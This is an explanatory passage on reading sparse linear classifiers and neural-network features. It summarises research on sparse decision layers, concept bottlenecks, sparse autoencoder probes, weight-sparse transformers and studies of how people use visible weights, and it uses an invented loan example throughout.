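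Bad advice can also cost the lender money. If 100 such applicants doubled their limits and their true risk stayed at 23%, the lender would accept them all expecting 8 defaults and get about 23. A lender that tells applicants what level of credit use would have got them accepted should not promise that reaching it will make the loan easier to repay. Where it can, it should recommend an action, such as paying off debt, instead of a target ratio. It should also compare predicted and actual defaults among people who reapply after following its advice.

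## Reading sparse classifiers built on neural network features

The lender knew what each attribute meant before it fitted any weights, but text and images don't arrive as a table of meaningful attributes. Suppose the lender also asks applicants to write a paragraph about why they need the loan. A neural network can turn each paragraph into several hundred numbers, its features, and a sparse linear layer can then predict default from a few of them. If feature 212 has a weight of 0.5, one more unit of it adds 0.5 to the score, as before. But the lender can't give an applicant "feature 212" as a reason. Someone has to find out what in a paragraph makes the feature large, and they can get this wrong even when they read the weight correctly.

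### Sparse decision layers

Most neural network classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers compute features, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of those features. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the last layer uses 2,048 features to score the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so it has about two million weights.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this dense layer with a sparse one and left the rest of the network unchanged. They standardised the features, fitted the new layer with an elastic net at many penalty strengths, and chose the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, this layer used 20 to 30 features per class and was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the dense layer.

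A reader could also try to understand the dense layer from its largest weights alone. To test this approach, Wong and colleagues measured each layer's accuracy using only its top features, then only the rest. The text tasks use BERT, a language model.

| Task | Top features | Dense: all | Dense: top only | Dense: rest only | Sparse: all | Sparse: top only | Sparse: rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
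| ImageNet photographs | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Movie reviews | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The dense layer for movie reviews did little better than guessing whether a review was positive when it used only the five features with the largest weights, and removing those features barely reduced its accuracy. Studying them would therefore reveal very little about how the model classifies. In the sparse layer, the top five features were enough for the full 90% accuracy. Collinearity is a likely reason for the difference, since the dense layer's largest weights may mostly cancel out. For the scenes, the features were redundant instead. The top ten were enough on their own, and so were all the others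 without them. The sparse layer also lost the most accuracy on the scenes, about six percentage points.

To find out what a text feature responds to, Wong and colleagues took the sentences in which it was largest, used LIME to find the words responsible, and displayed them as a word cloud. For images, they also generated a picture that made the feature as large as possible. Pictures generated from ordinary image networks are often hard to interpret, so most of their examples come from a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input.

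They then tested whether people could use these pictures. Annotators saw five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs matched them best. The correct answer was the photograph that the model rated most likely to belong to that class. Annotators were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one; guessing would give 33%. Five features are much of what the sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny fraction of the dense layer's 2,048. The test therefore shows that a handful of features represents a sparse layer much better than a dense one, but it doesn't show that each feature is clearer.

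The word clouds also revealed a fault in a published "debiased" BERT model for detecting toxic comments. Its developers had trained it because an earlier version treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the sparse layer for the debiased version, these identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity, and no longer appeared as evidence for it.

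Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had labelled correctly. The label changed to non-toxic 74% of the time. The original dense model changed its label for 62% of the same comments, so the bias found through the sparse layer was also present in the model that people used. The size of the bias is less clear. In the examples the paper prints, the score started at only 0.51 or 0.52 and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, so a small drop was enough to change the label.

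### Concept bottlenecks

Developers of a concept bottleneck model start by naming the concepts it will use. In the original design, from 2020, they train a network to estimate concepts such as "yellow beak" and classify from those estimates alone. This requires many images that people have labelled with every concept. Later methods convert an existing network instead, often by using a model trained on images and text to connect the network's features to a list of words. These methods assume that the network represents the concepts on the list.

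*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) avoids that assumption by extracting the concepts from the network's activations. The method finds a set of directions that together approximately reproduce the activations. It then measures how closely each image's activations align with each direction and fits a sparse linear layer to these measurements. The resulting classifier was 79.6% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original network and 78.1% for an earlier method that used a list of words.

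The penalty limited the number of concepts per class, but the model still used nearly all 3,000 concepts for an average image, because each of the 1,000 classes relied on different ones. Schrodi and colleagues therefore added a gate,

gated value = max(0, similarity − offset)

with a learned offset for each concept, so that weakly present concepts become exactly zero. The average image then used 21 concepts, and accuracy fell only to 79.0%. On a dataset of bird species the gate was less effective and left 81 of 200 concepts. A reader who only wants to know why the model preferred one class to another can also subtract one class's weights from the other's, which leaves few concepts even without a gate.

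A classifier can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes earlier findings that random concepts can match the original network's accuracy if there are enough of them and the final layer is dense. To see why, suppose a network has features h₁ and h₂, and the meaningless concepts are c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. A score of 3h₁ then equals 1.5c₁ + 1.5c₂, so the final layer can undo the mixing and reproduce every prediction. With hundreds of features, this takes hundreds of nonzero weights, more than a sparse layer has.

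Accuracy with a small number of concepts is therefore more informative. The usual measure is the average number of nonzero weights per class, but limiting this average also limits the total vocabulary when there are few classes. For example, two classes with five concepts each can use at most ten concepts in total. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore proposes counting the concepts that contribute to each decision.

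Under tight sparsity limits, results vary widely between tasks. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than double its baseline but far below an ordinary network. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) found that making a standard model's final layer sparse worked poorly, unlike in the tests by Wong and colleagues. The method in *AnyBottle* (2026) matched or beat the original model on most of six image datasets. On three of them, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. Some of these datasets have only about ten classes, so they require far fewer distinctions than ImageNet.

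### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Concept bottlenecks need either a list of concepts or a way to discover them. A sparse autoencoder is a popular way to discover them in language models. It is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations x as a combination of a few features:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b), and x ≈ W_dec z

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The list z is usually much longer than x, but only a few dozen of its thousands of entries are active for any one word. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, while a sparse autoencoder's features tend to respond to one.

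A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations. To build one from autoencoder features, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects the k features whose averages differ most between the two classes and fits a linear classifier to them. This is faster than fitting a lasso to all the features, but it evaluates each feature separately, so it cannot find a suppressor and may select several features that carry the same information.

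Peng and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 text tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on autoencoder features were no more accurate than classifiers built on the model's own activations, even when data were scarce, labels were noisy or one class was rare. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reason is that the autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites the activations.

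Some other studies found an advantage for autoencoder features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that these studies combined the words of a text differently and used different baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that part of the apparent advantage disappeared when the ordinary probe could also use every word instead of only the last. A fair comparison between a sparse probe and an ordinary one should therefore give both the same words.

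The problem also occurs with artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and treated each autoencoder feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembled. The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes reached 0.97. Only the probes learned from labels, so the comparison measures how much detection performance a user loses by relying on ready-made features.

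A single feature may also be inadequate for a task where a combination works well. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on all 256 dimensions of a physics model reached an AUC of 0.925 at predicting large errors in a particle's estimated direction. No individual autoencoder feature passed the paper's tests for that task.

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. To study why some headlines attract more readers, for example, a researcher can train an autoencoder on the headlines, select the features that best predict engagement and then work out what they mean. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result of this kind, in which headlines that mention surprise or shock attracted more engagement. A researcher who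 already suspected surprise could have tested for it directly. The argument fits the evidence well, but correct labels matter even more in this kind of study, because the researcher reports the label as the finding.

### Features that do not recur

A second autoencoder, trained on the same data from a different random start, may not find the same features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared such training runs for ten language models. They ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened without each one, and counted a feature as matched if the other run had one pointing in a similar direction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about half of 50 randomly chosen features.

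The cause is a few extremely large values in the activations, which make most of the variation lie along a single direction v. An autoencoder can reproduce this direction in many ways. One feature that points along v can represent 10v by itself. Two features that point along v + u and v − u can also do it, because

5(v + u) + 5(v − u) = 10v

Here u can be any direction at right angles to v, so different runs produce different pairs. Deleting one feature of the pair removes half of v and leaves an unwanted −5u or +5u. Delisle and Tan found that these remainders caused most of the damage from deletion. The features looked important because their u terms had cancelled each other, not because each feature stood for an important concept. Collinear attributes with large opposite weights behave in much the same way.

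Penalising the size of the activations favours the single aligned feature. In GPT-2, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 6% to 95%. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove v before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. For an existing autoencoder, an analyst can exclude features partly aligned with v from the ranking. The two Gemma models they tested needed no remedy, since about 90% of their top features already recurred.

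The ranking was by importance to the language model, not by weight in a classifier. Delisle and Tan also fitted 20-feature probes to four text tasks, and the repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model, so the problem can't be detected from accuracy. Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred. Resampling the lender's applicants would not reveal this instability, because every resample would use the same autoencoder. The lender would also have to train a second autoencoder and check whether the features its classifier selected have close matches there.

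### The quality of feature labels

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description. Another model then tries to predict from the description alone where the feature is active in other texts.

Published feature labels can be missing or doubtful. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important features on Neuronpedia, a public database. Three had no example texts for checking a label, and one of those also had no label. The fourth had both, but its strongest examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match its label.

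Delisle and Tan measured how well labels for the most important features predicted activity in new texts. For Pythia-1.4B, one of eight models tested, the AUC was only 0.55. It rose to 0.73 when they removed the dominant direction before training, although scores fell for two of the others. The original features were hard to label partly because they did not stand for anything in particular.

A label describes when a feature is active, which is what a reader of a sparse classifier needs, because the classifier uses only the feature's value. The label does not describe how the feature affects the language model, which Liu and Deng (2026) examined in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* using the model's weights. By their criteria, about a quarter of features in the Gemma-2 models push the output towards a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". That share depends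 on the cut-offs they chose, but their results suggest that many features have no simple meaning of this kind.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) test whether a language model still predicts well when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations. An autoencoder could pass this test even if nobody understood any of its features.

### Attributes with a written definition

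Another option is to avoid unlabelled features altogether. SeqMaestro, Saveliev and colleagues' system for DNA and RNA sequences, uses attributes that a short program can compute, such as the number of times C is followed by G. A language model proposes many of these programs, but the classifier uses only their outputs. The code defines what each attribute measures, so readers don't have to guess.

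SeqMaestro reduces each model to ten attributes, then checks whether each attribute recurs in random subsamples, whether it is associated with the outcome by itself, and how much accuracy the model loses without it.

In one study, the task was to find the DNA segments where a certain chemical mark returns first after a drug removes it. Several kinds of model independently selected the density of C–G pairs, which biologists already knew to be important. By itself, this attribute had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the best ten-attribute models and 0.64 for models limited to the base at each position. To check that the language model was not just recalling the literature, Saveliev and colleagues ran a similar analysis without telling it what the data were about, and got the same result.

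These models matched or beat a neural network trained on the same sequences on five of seven datasets. The attributes can still miss information that a larger network contains. On the embryonic brain and limb data, ten sequence attributes reached an AUC of 0.742. Ten outputs of AlphaGenome, a deep learning model that predicts laboratory measurements from DNA, reached 0.888, and all 1,617 outputs reached 0.949. AlphaGenome also had the advantage of using 16,384 bases of DNA around each region instead of 256.

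AlphaGenome's ten outputs also have names, but they were less informative about the biology. They included proteins active in most tissues, while the sequence attributes pointed to two families of proteins that could switch on genes in the brain. Which set is better depends on whether the user wants the most accurate prediction or an idea to test in the laboratory.

### Single weights in weight-sparse transformers

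In all these classifiers, only the last step is sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the whole network sparse. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

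Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest part of each network that could do a simple task, replacing everything else with its average value. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall performance. One model needed only nine connections to decide whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. Another estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that it would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

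These weights are still harder to read than those in a linear classifier, because the effect of a weight deep inside a transformer depends on the input. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short conditions that might describe those places, such as "the word is import or from".

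Each condition was scored by deleting a weight everywhere, then restoring it in only some places. Suppose that deleting the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the condition holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, the condition accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the condition does not hold leaves an increase of 0.0009, those places account for the other 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, here 90%. A condition passes if it scores at least 75% and holds in no more than half of all places. Without that limit, a condition that is always true would score 100%.

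| Model | Weights that pass on the same text | On one new sample | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, trained on code | 37% | 35% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, trained on simple stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. More than a tenth of the dense models' weights seemed to have a clear description on the text used to write the conditions, but almost none of these descriptions fit new text. The rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the conditions, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The advantage of sparse models is therefore better established than the exact figure of 10% or 15%.

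Some of the descriptions are more precise than a label for a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the code model responded to numbers, and several of its nine input weights mattered for numbers of a particular length, such as two or three digits. But most nonzero weights, even in the best model, had no reliable description. The descriptions also give only the conditions under which a weight matters, not what it does. Those conditions could refer only to nearby words and symbols, so they could not express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

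### Checks on a classifier's features

Before reading the weights of a sparse classifier built on network features, an analyst should measure its accuracy with only the top features and again with only the rest. *ESSI* (2026) uses this kind of check to choose the number of features, taking the smallest number whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all of them, measured on held-out images. *ESSI* fits a new probe for each number of features, which tests whether those features contain enough information. Wong and colleagues instead tested the existing layer, which shows whether its largest weights explain its decisions. The five features that gave 53% accuracy on movie reviews might do much better after refitting, but the original weights would still mislead a reader.

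Deleting a feature shows how much a particular decision depends on it. In a linear layer, the effect is the feature's contribution measured against its average. Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet layer's mistakes. They showed annotators a picture of the top feature for the wrongly predicted class, without naming the class. Annotators said it matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature, so the mistakes often had a visible cause.

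Deleting a feature doesn't show what it stands for, so the analyst should also edit the input. Wong and colleagues replaced a positive word in a review with a negative word linked to the same feature. This reversed the sparse model's prediction 73% of the time and the dense model's 52%. It also helps to compare features. Liu and Deng deleted features to study their effect on a language model's output, and paired each one with another feature of similar strength that was active at the same word. The feature they expected to matter had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs.

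Labels need testing on examples that were not used to write them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model to write varied new sentences from the label alone, so that researchers can see whether the feature is active in them. This test catches labels that are too broad. If a feature responds only to rabbits but has the label "animals", sentences about cats will not activate it. The test misses labels that are too narrow, and finding those requires checking labels against a random selection of texts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) translates and rewords sentences, and compares Serbian in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A feature whose label describes a topic should stay active through these changes.

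Suppose the lender's feature 212 has the label "mentions overdue bills". In 1,000 new paragraphs, the feature is active in 100, and readers find overdue bills in 80, including 60 where the feature is active. The classifier would raise the score of 40 applicants who never mentioned overdue bills, and a notice giving that as the reason would be false. The lender can instead follow a suggestion from Peng and colleagues and have people or a language model mark every paragraph for overdue bills. The lender can then refit the classifier with this yes-or-no attribute in place of the feature. If the predictions on held-out applicants are just as good, the lender can use the attribute instead of the feature. If they get worse, the feature contains something that the label leaves out.

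## Presenting the weights to the people who use them

A lender that has checked its attributes and weights still has to show them to loan officers, applicants and auditors. Rudin expects a judge who can see a formula to notice and allow for what it leaves out. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people use visible weights this way. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people.

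### Experiments on apartment prices

The participants, recruited online in the United States, estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York City with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-attribute formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

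The eight-attribute model used these numbers and six more weights. For all the ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed between groups.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they guessed the model's prediction for each new apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary apartments.

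| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two attributes, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight attributes, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight attributes, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
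| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing two weights reduced the error in guessing the model's prediction by about a third. Seeing eight did not reduce it at all.

People who could predict the model better did not follow it more closely, although they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. The planned comparison was between a model with two visible weights and one with eight hidden weights. The gap between people's estimates and the model's was $4,000 larger with visible weights, which could be due to chance. The reported test implies a standard error of about $6,000, so visible weights are unlikely to have reduced the gap by much more than $10,000.

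People made much more accurate estimates when they had a model, but seeing its weights did not improve their estimates further. The group that saw eight weights had the largest errors of the four groups, though only by about 1% of the average price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that one weight may have confused this group. The model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, because that number correlates with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have thought the negative weight was a mistake.

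The team also tested whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong. Because the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. The last apartment, which the team invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1.5 million. Participants who saw two weights estimated $1.48 million on average, while the other three groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. Overall, people who saw weights corrected the model less. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

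In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated every price without a model. The team then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Again, people with two visible weights did not follow the model significantly more than people with eight hidden weights. But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse at catching the model's large errors.

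The team suspected that in the earlier experiments the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that guessing the model's prediction had fixed a high price in their minds. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-attribute model, therefore left out the guessing step. Half the participants also saw a message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table shows the average estimates for two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

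| Apartment | Model's prediction | Weights visible, no message | Weights hidden, no message | Weights visible, message | Weights hidden, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights gave estimates $110,000 higher for both apartments than people who didn't. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to $50,000 for the smaller one, and that remaining difference could be due to chance.

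A lender could use similar messages. Suppose an applicant owes $190 on a card with a limit of $200. Credit use is 95%, so with no missed payments and six years in the job, the predicted risk is 46%. A loan officer focusing on the three weights may not notice how small the debt is, but a warning about the unusually low limit would draw attention to it. The lender would need a way to detect such cases, whereas the researchers already knew which apartments were odd because they had designed them using the visible weight on bathrooms. Weights can therefore help a developer look for failures even if they distract someone judging one case after another.

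The experiments are limited because the model was a regression rather than a classifier, and the participants were non-experts who were paid a fixed amount regardless of accuracy.

### Later studies with classifiers and experts

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people with a neural network that sorted wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. Some participants saw the weights of a logistic regression that approximated the network, not the network's own weights. Others saw a small decision tree or a mixture of the two. The regression and the tree each agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases. Participants predicted the network's label for 40 cases, then tried to reverse the label in 40 more by changing one attribute.

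Neither the weights nor the tree was always better. For mushrooms, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, people predicted 65.6% of labels correctly with the weights in view and 78.7% with the tree in view. For wine, people working from memory predicted 72.3% correctly if they had learned weights and 63.9% if they had learned a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suited the wine data because its relationships were closer to linear.

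Reversing a label was much harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. So a lender should not expect applicants to work out from the weights what would change its decision, and should calculate this for them.

Showing three weights instead of six made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the apartment results, because each combination of data, format and number of weights had fewer than 30 people. The study also excluded 300 people, nearly half of everyone tested, who failed questions about the display, so the general public would probably do worse.

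In an earlier part of the study, 24 students described their reasoning aloud. Some multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added up the results. Others looked only at the sign of the weight and whether the value was high or low. One student found the arithmetic too hard when the total was close to zero, where the label changes. For a lender, a rough estimate is also most likely to give the wrong decision near this cut-off.

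Expertise may not solve these problems. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, on additive models, which use curves instead of single weights. With one type of model, people who rated themselves as more expert were no more accurate. That sample is too small to settle the question, but Kaur and colleagues, cited in the final version of the apartment study, found that data scientists over-trusted and misused two explanation tools. AI researchers and practitioners in the survey on logistic weights also struggled to judge the size of an effect.

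### What a report on the weights should contain

An auditor needs enough information to recalculate any decision and to judge how far to trust each weight. The table gives the entries for each attribute of the loan classifier. The lender and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Credit limit in use | Missed payments | Years in present job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 percentage point | 1 payment | 1 year |
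| Range in the data | 0 to 100 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 40 |
| Raw weight | 0.04 | 0.7 | −0.06 |
| Standardised weight | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Reference point (average applicant) | 40 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Selected in resampled data | 100% | 97% | 70% |
| Standardised weight in scorecards within 1% of the best loss | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.85 | −0.45 to 0 |
| Correlated substitutes | Last month's credit use | None found | Income |

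The remaining entries describe the classifier as a whole, and these figures are also invented.

| Entry | Loan classifier |
|---|---|
| Positive class | Default |
| Intercept | −3.59 |
| Cut-off | Decline at a predicted risk of 20% or more |
| Performance on 1,000 new applicants | AUC 0.78; average predicted risk 16%, actual default rate 17% |
| Attributes considered and dropped | Income, last month's credit use |
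| Meaning of "relies on" | The formula uses these attributes |

The report should give the AUC and the default rates because the percentage of correct predictions can mislead. With a default rate of 17%, a classifier that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 83% of the time. The report should also define each attribute exactly, including the period over which the lender counts missed payments.

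The last entry covers which conclusions the weights support. The lender could add: "We use these weights to calculate the score. They are not evidence that changing an attribute would change an applicant's chance of repaying." Any claim about association or causation would need separate evidence.

The apartment results are a reason not to show all of this to every user. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until users ask for them, and having users make their own prediction first. The third experiment gives some support to having users predict first, but none of the four experiments tested showing weights only on request.

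### Tables, bar charts and point scores

A table suits auditors and developers because it contains the exact numbers. An applicant needs something simpler, such as a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to their score, measured against the average applicant.

The bars should start from a central line, pointing right for contributions that raise the risk and left for those that lower it. The chart should name the reference point and show the cut-off. The first declined applicant's contributions add up to 3.35, and the lender accepts only people whose total is below 0.61. Without the cut-off, the applicant cannot tell how far they were from being accepted.

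*A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026) compared bar and pie charts in an app that estimates diabetes risk. The app's 12 users rated each 3.75 out of 5 for clarity on average. People with backgrounds in accounting or business preferred bars, while those who cared more about appearance preferred pies. The sample is tiny, and clarity ratings don't show whether people read the charts correctly. Pie slices also can't show negative contributions, which is a stronger objection to using them.

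A point score suits staff who must work without a computer. Ustun and Rudin quote authors from medicine, criminal justice and finance who prefer points because people can add them easily, remember them and explain them. The lender could make one point equal to 0.1 of the score.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Each full 10% of the credit limit in use | 4 |
| Each missed payment | 7 |
| Each full 5 years in present job | −3 |

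It would decline anyone with 23 points or more. The first declined applicant has 36 + 14 = 50 points. But this table is a slightly different classifier from the original formula. Someone who uses 59% of their limit, has missed no payments and has just started a job has an exact risk of 23%, so the original formula declines them. They get only 20 points, which corresponds to a risk of 17%, so the point score accepts them. If staff make decisions with the points, the lender has to test and document the point score, not just the original formula.

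With a score chart, users don't have to add up points. *Petal-X* (2024) describes one for heart disease that divides age into five-year bands and blood pressure into bands of 20 units. Each coloured cell gives the risk for a person in the middle of that cell's bands. Such charts have room for only a few attributes. With five bands for credit use, four for missed payments and three for time in the job, the lender's chart would already need 60 cells.

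| Reader | Task | Suitable display | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or developer | Check the formula and its evidence | Full table | Too many numbers for quick decisions |
| Applicant | Understand one decision | Bar chart with the cut-off | Depends on the reference point |
| Loan officer | Calculate a score by hand | Point score | Rounding can change decisions |

No study has compared these three displays of the same classifier on these tasks, so a lender should test them on its own staff and applicants. The tests should measure whether people reach the right answer, because their confidence in the model can be misleading. In the first apartment experiment, people who used a model with two visible weights were more confident in it than people who used one with eight hidden weights, but they did not follow it more.

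### Whether published weights invite gaming

Lenders may object that applicants will use published weights to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) calls this "gaming" and studies how to choose a classifier when applicants respond to it. The applicant who got accepted by having their credit limit doubled is an example of gaming.

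Keeping the weights secret does not prevent gaming. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to improve their results when they don't know the classifier, for example by opening or closing credit cards. Many borrowers already know that lenders look at credit use, and notices to declined applicants list the main attributes. But publishing the weights and the cut-off tells people exactly how large a change they need, so secrecy may still reduce gaming somewhat. Both papers are theoretical and do not measure by how much.

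The better reply to gaming is to choose attributes that applicants would find hard to change without becoming safer borrowers. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models gaming as a map of the changes each person can make. An applicant can move from 60% credit use to 30% with one request for a higher limit, but cannot easily erase a missed payment. The lender could replace the credit-use ratio with the amount owed, which a higher limit does not reduce. It could also ask the employer how long the applicant has worked there. Publishing the weights helps because outsiders can point out weaknesses that the lender has missed.

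*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* considers another defence, choosing at random between several classifiers. If the lender uses the ratio for half its applicants and the amount owed for the other half, doubling the limit helps only half the time, so fewer people will bother. The paper shows that the best random mixture is never less accurate than the best single classifier when people game the system. But two identical loan applicants could get different decisions, and the lender would have to tell one of them that the reason was partly chance. Using attributes that are harder to game avoids this problem and lets the lender publish its weights.
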